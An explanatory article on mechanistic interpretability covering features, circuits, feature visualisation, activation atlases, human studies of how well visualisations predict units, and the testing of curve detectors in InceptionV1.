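# Finding and comparing features in neural networks with feature visualisation, circuits and sparse autoencoders

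## What a feature is, and how the search for features began

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers called weights. Nobody chooses the weights by hand. A training procedure adjusts them over many examples until the program does its task well, so people who train a network to tell a Siberian husky from an Eskimo dog can measure how often it succeeds without knowing how it does so. Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to find out how. Researchers look for the patterns that parts of a trained network detect, and then for how its weights build one pattern out of others. Chris Olah, who has worked on the problem since the mid-2010s, explained his interest in a 2021 80,000 Hours interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. He wants to know how trained networks classify images, because no programmer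 can directly write a program that does so.

### Units, layers and channels

A unit, also called a neuron, is one number that the network computes from numbers it computed earlier. The network multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and replaces the total by zero if it is negative. This last step is the rectified linear function, or ReLU. The result is the unit's activation:

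activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

An invented unit receives input from a wheel detector at 2.0, a car-window detector at 1.0 and a fur detector at 0.5. Its weights are 0.8, 0.6 and −1.2, and its bias is −0.5. The total is 1.6 + 0.6 − 0.6 − 0.5 = 1.1, so the activation is 1.1. If the fur detector rises to 2.0, the total falls to −0.7 and the activation is zero. The positive weights make the unit respond to wheels and windows, and the negative weight means a strong enough fur input can switch it off.

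Units are arranged in layers, each of which takes its inputs from the layer before. Much of the early work on features used one image network, InceptionV1, which Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) introduced as GoogLeNet in *Going deeper with convolutions*. It takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, passes it through 22 layers of weights and outputs a score for each of 1,000 categories. It won the classification task of the 2014 ImageNet contest (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019, *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*). Its main layers have short names such as 3a, 3b and 4e.

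An image network has to recognise a wheel anywhere in an image. InceptionV1 does this by convolution, sliding a small grid of weights, 5 by 5 for example, across the previous layer and computing the same weighted sum at every position. These sums form a map of where a pattern occurs, called a channel. Because every position in a channel uses the same weights, researchers usually count the whole channel as one unit. Layer 3b has 28 by 28 positions and 480 channels, which makes 376,320 activations but only 480 units. Layer 4e has a coarser map of 14 by 14 positions and 832 channels. These layers are two of the nine modules from which Szegedy and colleagues built the network. The modules' outputs total 5,488 channels, few enough for a small team to look at each one.

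### The transformer

Language models use a different design, the transformer. It cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes what happens next in terms of a residual stream, a vector that the model keeps for each token and updates at every layer. An attention layer copies information from one token's stream to another's. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then computes units much like the one above, separately for each token. Both kinds of layer take their input from the stream and add their output back to it, so at any depth the stream equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. A last step turns the final stream into a score for each possible next token.

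This design changes where one should look for features. In InceptionV1 the ReLU acts on every unit separately, which gives some reason to treat single units as natural parts. The residual stream has no such step. Elhage and colleagues point out that if one rotated its coordinates, and rotated all the matrices that read from it and write to it to match, the model would behave identically. By that argument, a single coordinate of the stream should have no special meaning. Yet individual coordinates do stand out in real models, according to a 2023 entry in the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a website that collects Anthropic's interpretability papers. The researchers tentatively attribute this to a quirk of the training algorithm.

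### Features, directions and circuits

The activations of a layer form a vector. A direction is a weighted combination of these activations, treated as a single quantity. If three units have the activations 1.1, 0 and 2.0, the direction with weights 0.6, 0 and 0.8 has the value 0.66 + 1.6 = 2.26. A single unit is the direction that gives that unit the weight 1 and all others 0.

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) found that random directions in InceptionV1 often seemed interpretable, though less often than single units did. They said they had almost no idea how to find meaningful directions, or whether any were especially meaningful.

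A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a curve or a floppy ear. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) define the term more loosely, as any single number computed from the input. They reserve "meaningful feature" for one that genuinely responds to a property somebody can put into words, even if noisily. The stricter sense is the useful one here, because the dispute is over whether networks contain meaningful features.

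A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. The connection between two units in adjacent layers is a single weight, or a small grid of weights in a convolutional layer. The strength of the connection between two directions is n₁Wn₂ᵀ, where the row vectors n₁ and n₂ describe the directions and the matrix W holds the weights between their layers. Many of the large convolutions in InceptionV1 come directly after a 1-by-1 convolution that reduces the number of channels. Olah and colleagues simplify these cases by multiplying the two sets of weights together, which leaves out the ReLU between them.

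Olah compares a network's units to the variables of a computer program and its weights to the code. He told 80,000 Hours that researchers have long inspected the weights of the first layer because the inputs there are the red, green and blue values of the image, which everyone understands. Deeper in the network, the meaning of the inputs isn't known in advance, so researchers must work out what the two units connected by a weight detect before they can interpret the weight.

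Researchers can look for structure in a neural network at different scales. At the smallest scale, they study a single feature, for instance by asking whether a unit responds only to curves. They can also ask how the network builds that curve detector from simpler parts, and whether it belongs to a family, which is a group of features in one layer that detect small variations of the same thing, such as the same curve at different angles. At the scale of the whole network, they can ask which features sit in which layers and whether features form larger groups, as cells form tissues. An answer at one scale doesn't settle the others, so a researcher could correctly identify every unit in a layer without knowing why the layer contains those units.

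### Single neurons and DeepDream

The practice of studying one unit at a time comes from visual neuroscience. In their 1962 work on the cat's visual cortex, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells while showing the animal simple patterns of light, and mapped what each cell responded to. Olah and colleagues adopted several methods from that tradition. They collect the natural images that activate a unit most, test the unit on artificial images, and plot how its response changes with the stimulus. They also credit the neuroscientist Brian Wandell with convincing them that families of neurons are important. A network is in some ways much easier to study than a cat's brain, because researchers can read every weight and different laboratories can examine exactly the same network.

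The other precursor is DeepDream, a technique for making images that Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) described in *Inceptionism*. They gave a network a photograph, chose a layer, and altered the photograph to strengthen whatever that layer had detected in it. Lower layers produced strokes and simple ornaments, while higher ones filled clouds with animals. A related experiment started from noise and altered it to resemble a particular category. The images for dumbbells included muscular arms, and the researchers suspected that the training images had never shown a dumbbell without somebody lifting it. The pictures could therefore reveal what a network had learned, including mistakes that its score on test images might hide. According to Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), the work in Distill two years after DeepDream applied the same techniques to individual neurons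 instead of whole layers.

### The three claims of "Zoom In"

In March 2020 Olah and five colleagues at OpenAI published *Zoom In*, the essay that gave the search for features its programme. It makes three claims about neural networks:

1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. They correspond to directions, and people can study and understand them rigorously.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also study and understand rigorously.
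3. Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks.

Olah and colleagues called these claims speculative and compared them with three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Schwann claimed that the cell is the unit of structure and organisation in living things, and that it exists both as a distinct entity and as a building block of the organism. Biologists still accept both claims. His third claim, that cells form freely, much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues concluded that a strong version of an idea is worth stating even when it may be false. They also meant their own claims partly as advice about how to study networks, which makes those claims harder to refute than they look.

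Some of the claims could be true even if others are false, but the second claim, about circuits, depends on the first, about features, because a connection between two things nobody understands can't be read as a step in an algorithm. The first claim is about directions rather than units because some units respond to several unrelated things. The essay proposes a test for the second claim, which is that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what editing its weights will change.

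The third claim, universality, could be false even if the other two are true, and the authors admitted that their evidence for it was anecdotal. It still matters a great deal in practice. If it holds in a strong form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features and use it to study many networks. If it is mostly false, they would have to study a few important models one at a time and start again whenever a new model replaced an old one.

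### The sceptics

Many researchers in 2020 doubted that networks contain meaningful features, or at least features much richer than texture. The best-known evidence came from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018), which compared how convolutional neural networks (CNNs) and people classified pictures whose shape and texture disagree. One picture combined the shape of a cat with the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50, a standard image network, gave 63.9% to Indian elephant, 26.4% to indri (a kind of lemur) and 9.6% to black swan, leaving almost nothing for any cat. People relied much more on shape. When the researchers trained the same architecture on a stylised version of ImageNet, it learned to use shape too, so the preference for texture doesn't come from the architecture alone. Work on measuring and reducing this bias continues, for example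 in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (2026).

This experiment measures a network's answers, not what its units detect. A network could contain good shape detectors and still base its final answer on texture, so the elephant-skinned cat doesn't refute the first claim. It does show that the claim needs stronger evidence, because a unit that responds to pictures of dogs may only be detecting fur. Olah and colleagues conceded that the field had no clear language for the difference between an object detector and a detector for a texture that happens to occur with that object. This is why curves became their test case. *Curve Detectors*, a later article in the same series, argues that curves are a modest step beyond the edge detectors that nearly everyone accepts, and that they are easy to draw artificially, which allows strict tests.

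Another worry is that people could understand each part of a network and still not understand the whole. In an online discussion of *Zoom In*, one reader gave the example of Conway's Life, a game played on a grid in which simple rules fix the next state of every square. Anyone can predict a single square, but predicting the whole board takes a lot of computation. In 2020, Olah and colleagues hoped, but had not shown, that statements about a model's behaviour could be broken down into statements about its circuits with enough effort. A year later, Olah estimated that the largest circuit his group had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions.

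### From image networks to language models

The programme has moved with Olah between employers. He worked on DeepDream and feature visualisation at Google and helped to found Distill, an online journal for clear explanations of technical work. He then led the interpretability team at OpenAI, where the group's series of articles on InceptionV1 began with *Zoom In* and ran until April 2021. By then he had left to help start Anthropic, where the work on language models began in December 2021 with a paper on very small transformers by Elhage and colleagues. The researchers left out the MLP layers, on which they had made little progress.

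In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Olah recalls that the group had no way at the time to extract features from superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units by overlapping them. In October 2023, Anthropic's researchers reported that they had extracted many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained for this purpose. Gorton (2024) applied the method to the older image network in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* and found curve detectors that studying single units had missed.

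The models studied have since grown to commercial scale. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced mechanisms inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic was selling to customers. For *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained models so that their internal steps would be simpler to trace. Anthropic still uses sparse autoencoders, and its June *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes work on a new variant.

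## How feature visualisation generates the input a unit responds to

To learn what a unit in an image network detects, a researcher can look for an image that activates it strongly. The researcher can choose one from an existing collection or use feature visualisation to generate one from scratch. *Feature Visualization* set out the version of the method that later researchers tested.

### Climbing the gradient

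Training adjusts a network's weights and leaves the images alone. Feature visualisation keeps the weights fixed and adjusts a single image:

1. Start with an image x made of random noise.
2. Run x through the network and record the activation a(x) of the chosen unit.
3. Compute the gradient of a(x) with respect to the pixels. The gradient has one number for each pixel value, which gives the rate at which the activation would rise if that value rose slightly.
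4. Move all the pixel values a small step in the direction that raises the activation, then go back to step 2.

For InceptionV1 the gradient contains 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. Training already needs a fast way to work backwards through the layers, and the same calculation can carry on to the pixels. With a penalty for unnatural images, one step is

x ← x + η ∇ₓ[a(x) − λR(x)]

where η is the step size, R(x) is the regulariser, a penalty that grows as the image becomes less natural, and λ sets how much the penalty counts.

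The target a(x) can be any quantity that the network computes, such as a unit's activation at one position in the image or its average over the whole channel. Most of the pictures in the 2017 article use the channel average. For a direction v, the target is the dot product h·v, where h is the layer's activation vector. Adding a unit for black-and-white images to one for mosaics produced a black-and-white mosaic. DeepDream's target is the sum of the squared activations in a layer.

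To visualise a class such as "dumbbell", one can maximise either its logit, which is the score the network computes for the class, or its probability, which the softmax computes from the logits of all the classes. The researchers got better images by maximising the logit. Maximising the probability works poorly, perhaps because the easiest way to raise it is often to make the other classes less likely, though the researchers noted that the softmax might simply make optimisation harder.

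### Why the plain version produces noise

Without a regulariser, the algorithm usually produces an image full of high-frequency patterns, meaning fine speckle that changes from one pixel to the next. The unit responds strongly to this speckle, although nothing like it occurs in photographs. Traces of what the unit really detects may appear after many steps, but the speckle dominates. This speckle seems closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered, often imperceptibly, to make a network misclassify them.

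Part of the cause is the layers that shrink the map of positions by skipping some or pooling neighbouring ones. When the gradient passes back through such a layer, some pixels receive more of it than their neighbours, which leaves a checkerboard pattern. *Feature Visualization* presents this as only a partial explanation. Researchers have several remedies, but most have drawbacks.

A frequency penalty directly discourages the speckle. Total variation, a common choice of R(x), adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Blurring the image after every step has a similar effect. Both methods suppress real edges along with the noise, because a sharp edge is also a large difference between neighbouring pixels. A bilateral filter, which smooths an image but preserves its edges, works slightly better.

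Random transformations shift, rescale and rotate the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes keep gaining strength. A shift of three pixels leaves a curve intact but removes the effect of speckle that depends on exact alignment. In the 2017 recipe, the algorithm takes 2,560 steps, and at each one it shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels.

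The third remedy uses a Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves, from gradual changes in brightness across the whole picture to very fine stripes. The algorithm adjusts the strengths of these waves instead of the pixels, on a scale that gives all frequencies equal energy. Fine stripes carry little of the energy in ordinary photographs, so this scaling slows their growth. The researchers also corrected for the tendency of a pixel's red, green and blue values to rise and fall together.

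Changing the coordinates doesn't move the peaks of the activation, but it can change which peak the algorithm reaches. The researchers couldn't tell whether the Fourier version only speeds up the ascent or also changes where it ends. Ordinary ascent kept improving as they added steps, which suggests that it is just slower. But the Fourier version also reduced the speckle when they switched off every other remedy, which suggests that it changes the result too.

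Some researchers train a second network to generate realistic images, then search only its outputs for images that strongly activate the unit. This gives the most photographic results, but it is hard to tell which details come from the unit and which from the generator.

### Peaks that the algorithm never reaches

Gradient ascent climbs the nearest slope, which may not lead to the highest peak. Consider an invented unit with two inputs and the activation

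a = max(3x₁, 2x₂), where x₁² + x₂² = 1

The unit responds to either of two causes, and x₁ is the stronger one. The constraint keeps the inputs on a circle, much as pixel values have a limited range. Suppose gradient ascent starts at (0.17, 0.98), where the activation is 1.97. Moving towards (0, 1) raises the activation, so the algorithm goes to that point and stops, with an activation of 2. The activation at (1, 0) is 3, but on the way there it would first have to fall to 1.66, at (0.55, 0.83), and gradient ascent steps in the direction that increases the activation. If the starting point is random, the algorithm misses the stronger cause half the time.

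A perfect search would not solve the problem either, because it would always return (1, 0), and the researcher would conclude that the unit detects only x₁.

The diversity term is a partial answer. The algorithm generates several images at once and rewards them for differing from one another. For each image it computes a Gram matrix G, whose entry for channels i and j is

G_ij = Σ h_i(p) h_j(p), summed over all positions p

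An image's Gram matrix records which channels are active together, regardless of where in the image. The diversity term is minus the sum of the cosine similarities between the Gram matrices of all pairs of images, and the algorithm maximises it together with the activation. Images with the same mix of textures therefore get a low diversity score, even if their parts are in different places.

A unit in layer 4a shows why a diversity term helps. A single visualisation contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. With the diversity term, some images had no eyes and one had an upward curve, so the common element was mostly fur. Photographs that activated the unit supported this interpretation, including one of a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur. The same technique revealed another unit that responds to both cats and cars. However, pushing the images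 to differ can add details unrelated to the unit, such as stray eyes.

### Activation atlases

Units rarely act alone, and there are too many possible combinations to visualise them all. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* therefore looks at the combinations that occur on real images. The researchers ran a million training images through InceptionV1 and took the activation vector at one random position in each. They used UMAP, an algorithm that lays out high-dimensional data on a plane, to put similar vectors near each other. Then they drew a grid over the plane, averaged the vectors within each cell and generated an image for each average.

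For an average vector v, the target was

(h·v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)ⁿ

which is the dot product h·v multiplied n times by the cosine of the angle between h and v. Compared with the plain dot product, it favours images whose activations point the same way as v over images that merely produce large activations. Finally, the researchers labelled each cell with the class that it most supports. To estimate this support they multiplied the activations by the gradient of the class score and added up the products.

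In the atlas of layer 4c, animal heads change gradually into fur, then legs, then bare ground, beaches and water. Another atlas compared the evidence for "frying pan" with the evidence for "wok". Much of it concerned shape, but the wok side also had cells that looked like noodles. The researchers suspected that noodles appeared more often with woks than with frying pans in the training set, so they pasted noodles into the corner of frying-pan photographs. The network classified the altered photographs as woks 45% of the time, according to OpenAI.

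The researchers made other patches in the same way. Adding a small baseball to a picture of a grey whale changed the network's answer to great white shark, apparently because one detector responds both to the red stitching on a baseball and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. Ten patches, each applied to 1,000 images, changed the answer to the intended class about 40% of the time, and the best did so 93% of the time. Patches optimised to fool a network are much more reliable. The noodle patch is still good evidence for the atlas, because people used the atlas to predict an error that nobody had looked for, and then measured how often it occurred. However, the researchers chose the comparisons by hand, and they say that many pairs of classes reveal no such patch.

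Atlases are also useful for networks whose individual units are hard to interpret. Gilboa and Gur-Ari (2019), in *Wider Networks Learn Better Features*, used them to study networks with more units per layer, and found interpretable features in groups of neurons but not in individual ones. But an atlas can only show combinations that occur in its sample, and averaging may hide some of those. Atlases are also poor tools for comparing networks, because UMAP puts similar features in unrelated places each time. Even two layers of one network don't line up, and the researchers found it hard to learn anything from the atlases of two slightly different models.

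### Do the pictures help people predict a unit?

If a visualisation shows what a unit detects, someone who has seen it should be able to predict which new images will activate the unit. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this in two laboratory experiments on InceptionV1, with 10 and 23 participants. In the main task, participants saw nine images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

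Participants in the first experiment were right 82% of the time with synthetic images from the 2017 method and 92% of the time with photographs from ImageNet, which the researchers had meant as a simple baseline. They also answered 3.7 seconds faster on average with the photographs. Experts did no better than lay people. Choosing units that Olah's group had picked as especially interpretable made no significant difference either, so the published pictures probably weren't unusually favourable examples.

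Borowski and colleagues defend testing people on photographs by saying that researchers mainly want to explain how units behave on natural images, though this choice may give photographs an unfair advantage as explanations. They also point out that their test was easy, since the two new photographs came from opposite extremes of the unit's range.

*Feature Visualization* also argues for synthetic images on the grounds that optimisation separates the things that cause a response from things that merely occur with them. Dog eyes usually come with dog faces, so photographs may not reveal which of the two activates a unit. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) based an experiment on this claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*. They made two versions of a photograph that strongly activates a unit, covering a square of 90 by 90 pixels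 where this reduced the activation most in one version and least in the other. Participants had to pick the version that activated the unit more. The participants were 323 online workers and two of the researchers, who took part as experts.

| What participants saw first | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No reference images | 60% |
| Synthetic images | 68% |
| Photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred outside the key patch | 66–67% |

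Synthetic images helped a little, but no more than the alternatives. Two simple rules, such as choosing the version that leaves the main object visible, already reached 63%. Experts scored only 1 to 6 percentage points above the online workers, so carelessness among the workers doesn't explain the result. These results give little support to the claim about causes, although a square that covers about a sixth of the image is too large to separate an eye from the face around it.

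InceptionV1 does not seem to have been an unlucky or outdated choice. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the prediction task on 767 units from nine networks and found that none of the networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1. Photographs were more helpful than synthetic images in every network where the researchers compared them. Synthetic images were more helpful for a network trained to resist adversarial examples than for the others, though photographs remained much better even there. This improvement fits the idea that adversarial patterns are part of what spoils synthetic images.

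### Networks that produce misleading pictures

An unhelpful picture is one problem and a false one is another. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that somebody with access to a network can make its visualisations show almost anything. They started with a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to doughnuts. To these they added a small classifier E, which outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for the images that occur during feature visualisation. They then wired up a new unit A, whose activation amounts to

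A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F − k(1 − E))

where k is a very large number. For a photograph, E is 1, the first term vanishes and A equals F. During feature visualisation E is 0, the second term vanishes and A equals D. The unit therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualisation shows a doughnut. The classifier was right 99.49% of the time, because synthetic images look nothing like photographs at any stage of the process. After the researchers had put such a circuit on every unit in the last layer, InceptionV1's accuracy fell only from 69.146% to 68.744%.

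Their other method needs no classifier. Visualisations usually produce much larger activations than any photograph does, so the researchers added units to a ResNet-50 that stay inactive until the activation exceeds the range photographs produce. The visualisations of all 512 units in one layer became nearly identical, while the network's accuracy did not change. A company could in principle use these methods to deceive a regulator who relied on feature visualisation.

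Most networks contain no planted circuit, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unaltered InceptionV1. They visualised its class units and compared the activations that these images produced in each layer with those that photographs of the same class produced. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is that between photographs of different classes. The visualisations scored close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network. In those layers, the activations for a synthetic cat were no more similar to those for photographs of cats than to those for photographs of pizza. The similarity rose only in the last third.

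The researchers accept that a good visualisation may differ from photographs in low-level detail, but argue that it should match them in the middle layers, where units respond to parts of objects. This requirement is fair if the picture is meant to explain how the network processes photographs. But a low score doesn't prove that the picture shows the wrong cause, since a synthetic cat with odd textures and no background could still contain whatever the unit responds to.

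Their last argument is mathematical. Suppose a viewer knows a unit's highest and lowest activations and exactly which inputs produce them. Without strong further knowledge about the unit, no way of predicting its activation on other inputs can guarantee a smaller error than always guessing the midpoint between those two values. The viewer can't even be sure whether a new input's activation falls in the upper or lower half of the range. The invented unit above shows how this happens. Both max(3x₁, 2x₂) and the simpler unit 3x₁ peak at (1, 0) with a value of 3, but at (0, 1) the first gives 2 and the second gives 0. This worst-case result rules out a guarantee for neural networks in general, but it doesn't show that trained units are usually this hard to predict.

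### Defences and later methods

Olah and colleagues had proposed using visualisations alongside photographs. In their view, a visualisation establishes a causal link, because the algorithm put everything in the image there to raise the activation. Photographs then show how the unit behaves in practice and whether it responds to anything else. The doughnut circuit doesn't refute this, because doughnuts do activate the altered unit, but only in images that the classifier classifies as synthetic. The causal link can therefore be real but irrelevant to photographs, which is why checking the unit's response to photographs matters so much.

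Geirhos and colleagues similarly advise using feature visualisation to form hypotheses but not to confirm them, and always alongside other methods, though they warn that an adversary can manipulate natural examples too. They also want anyone who proposes a new visualisation method to run their similarity test on it.

Vision transformers, which apply the transformer design to images, had no generally accepted visualisation method in 2023. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, propose a single framework for convolutional networks and vision transformers that covers intermediate layers as well as outputs. They also use it to generate adversarial examples, and so study the patterns that the 2017 recipe tried to suppress. Extending the method to more networks makes it more widely useful, but doesn't answer the objection that a unit's peak activation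 reveals little about the rest of its range.

### Text and top-activating examples

Gradient ascent needs an input that it can change by tiny amounts. A pixel can become 1% brighter and the result is still an image, but there is no word 1% of the way from "cat" to "dog". An algorithm could smoothly adjust a token's vector instead, but the result would usually fall between tokens and correspond to no text. Trying every possible text isn't feasible either, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token sequences.

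Language model researchers therefore usually rely on top-activating examples. They run the model over a large collection of text, record the activation of a unit or direction at every token, and read the passages where it was highest. If these passages all concern legal contracts, for example, the researchers hypothesise that the unit detects legal language. The photographs in the human studies were also top-activating examples, and they did better than the synthetic images, so using such examples for text isn't merely a poor substitute for feature visualisation.

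Finding the passages in a collection that a unit responds to doesn't always show what causes the response. If those passages are all about contracts and all contain a phrase common in contracts, they can't show whether the unit responds to the phrase or to the subject. The search also can't reveal a response to something that the collection doesn't contain.

The images that activate a unit most strongly may also be a poor guide to how it behaves at lower activations. In their study of nine networks, Zimmermann and colleagues made the prediction task harder for two of them by keeping the same reference images but taking the new photographs from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations instead of the very top. Participants did much worse with natural reference images, and with synthetic ones they fell almost to chance. The activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate cluster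 at the top, so the extreme examples didn't seem to belong to a different kind of behaviour, and participants had learned less about the unit than their first scores suggested.

Those results come from image networks, but the same difficulty can arise with text. If a language model contained a unit like max(3x₁, 2x₂), and strong cases of x₁ were common in the collection, the twenty passages that activate the unit most would all show x₁. Also reading passages that activate it moderately could reveal x₂.

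## How a detector is tested and its circuit read from the weights

A picture can suggest what a unit detects, but researchers then have to test the suggestion. Olah's group at OpenAI spent months testing ten units in layer 3b of InceptionV1 that respond to curved lines and edges with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each unit responds to curves at a different angle. The group gave seven arguments that the units are curve detectors, four based on their behaviour and three on their weights. It suggested that researchers could use the same arguments on other features.

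In *Curve Detectors*, the claim that a unit detects curves has four parts. The curve itself must cause the activation, rather than something that usually accompanies it. The unit must respond to many kinds of curve, whatever their colour, brightness or texture. It must have no important second function. The ten units together must cover every orientation. A unit could meet some of these conditions and fail others, and no single test covers all four.

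### Testing how the units behave

The first argument comes from feature visualisation. Every image the researchers optimised to activate these units showed a curve, even when they added a diversity term to look for alternatives. This makes it unlikely that a unit responds about equally strongly to curves and to something unrelated. The images also contained short lines at right angles to the curve. The researchers considered several explanations for these lines but did not favour any of them.

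Visualisations show only the strongest responses, so the second argument uses photographs from the whole range of activations. The researchers focused on one unit, 3b:379, which activates in 11% of cases across the dataset, usually weakly. The photographs that activate it most contain curves like the one in its visualisation, while weaker activations come from curves that are too flat or slightly turned. Before the ReLU, the most negative values come from curves turned more than 45 degrees away.

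Nick Cammarata, the article's lead author, then labelled more than 800 images without seeing their activations. He had sampled a fixed number from each band of activation, so that the rare strong responses weren't lost among the weak ones. His four labels were:

- **curve:** a curve at about the right angle crosses most of the image
- **imperfect curve:** the curve has at least one serious defect, such as a corner in the middle
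- **unrelated:** the image has no curve
- **opposing curve:** the curve is more than 45 degrees off

The labels separated cleanly by activation, but many images that activated the unit had no curve that Cammarata could see. After looking at so many curves, he had also begun to see afterimages and couldn't tell faint curves from illusions. The researchers therefore multiplied each activation in the previous layer, 3a, by its weight to 3b:379, which shows what contributed to the response. This revealed a faint curve in many of the disputed images, and they concluded that the unit was better than a person at finding curves. They may be right, but they reached this conclusion by re-examining the disputed images without the precaution that had made the labels useful.

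Strong activations are so rare that most images with curves produce weak or zero activations, so a simple count would make the unit look like a poor detector. The researchers instead weighted each activation by its size, which measures its contribution to the unit's average output. Suppose a unit has an activation of 10 on 9% of images, 500 on 1% and zero on the rest. The strong activations contribute 5 to the average and the weak ones 0.9, so the strong ones account for about 85% of the output although they are only a tenth of the nonzero activations. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the output of 3b:379. The researchers attribute the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that activate the unit by mistake. The figure is consistent with a curve detector, but the weaker responses could also serve a second function.

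Photographs don't let researchers change one property at a time, so the third argument uses drawings. The researchers drew curves at many angles and curvatures and recorded each unit's response. The best drawings produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above the dataset average, and changing the colour made little difference. To check whether the units would respond to any shape containing a line at the right angle, they also drew corners and gradually rounded them. The activation rose as the corners became more like curves, which rules out a detector for straight lines or sharp corners. The drawings also exposed a weakness in the units, whose activation could change by several standard deviations when the angle or curvature changed by a barely visible amount.

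Drawings test only the properties that somebody thought to draw. In the next layer, 4a, unit 406 looked like a detector for upward curves, but it also responded at two other angles, which was confusing. Photographs showed that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle.

The fourth argument is joint tuning. The researchers rotated photographs that strongly activated one curve detector. As that unit's activation fell, the activation of the unit for the next orientation rose. There would be no reason to expect this orderly succession if the ten units detected unrelated things that happened to involve curves.

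A radial tuning curve plots each unit's response around a circle of orientations, and it shows the same kind of result for drawn curves. In layer 3b it has two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. Units that respond to curves at two different angles partly fill these gaps, and the curve detectors that Gorton found with a sparse autoencoder fill more of them. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) applies the test to a newer design. It uses drawn curves at different angles and curvatures, and plots each feature's highest activation at each angle. Using the maximum keeps the plot simple, but doesn't show how consistently the feature responds to other curves at that angle.

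### Reading a circuit

The remaining arguments are about weights. The curve detectors in layer 3b get most of their input from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in earlier layers. Each connection is a 5-by-5 grid of weights, one for each position of the earlier detector relative to the later one. A positive weight excites the later detector, and a negative weight inhibits it.

In an invented example, a 3-by-3 grid of weights connects a simple arch detector to a better one later in the network. The weight is 0.8 in the middle of the top row, 0.6 at both ends of the middle row and −0.1 in the other six positions. If an arch runs through the three positive positions and the simple detector has an activation of 1 in each, the total is 2.0. A straight line along the top row might activate the simple detector to only 0.3 in each position, for a total of 0.3 × (−0.1 + 0.8 − 0.1) = 0.18.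 The better detector therefore responds to pieces of curve that join into a larger curve.

The real grids have this form. When an early and a later detector have the same orientation, the positive weights between them lie along the curve, surrounded by small negative weights or zeros. If their orientations differ slightly, the positive weights are often stronger on the side of the curve where the early detector fits better. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights all along the curve. Across the ten detectors, the whole pattern rotates with the preferred orientation.

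The fifth argument is that the weights implement a method for detecting curves. Weights can reveal a second cause of the detector's firing even if none of the test images contains it. Olah and colleagues found no sign of one, but they couldn't rule it out because they didn't understand the purpose of many smaller weights.

The grids are not quite the weights that the network uses, because each one combines a 1-by-1 convolution with the larger convolution after it. The few channels between the two are called a bottleneck. Leaving out the biases, if U_ka is the weight from earlier channel a to bottleneck channel k, and V_k(p) is the weight from k at position p to the later unit, the unit receives

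Σ_p Σ_k V_k(p) · max(0, Σ_a U_ka x_a(p))

Without the ReLU, this reduces to a single expanded weight for each earlier channel and position,

E_a(p) = Σ_k V_k(p) U_ka

which connects two units that people can interpret. The simplification is exact where every bottleneck channel is active, but elsewhere it can mislead. Suppose one bottleneck channel computes max(0, A − B) and the later unit multiplies it by 2. The expanded weights are then 2 for A and −2 for B, so B appears to inhibit the later unit. But if A is 1 and B is 3, the real contribution is zero, not −4. B can cancel the effect of A but can't lower the unit's total any further. Negative expanded weights therefore need more caution than positive ones, including those in the curve circuit.

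The sixth argument is based on how later layers use the curve detectors. Units with strong weights from them include detectors for circles, spirals and curved surfaces, and the weights from each curve detector match where its curve would appear in the shape. The response to curves is therefore unlikely to be an accident that the network doesn't use, though the detectors could also have another use that the researchers missed.

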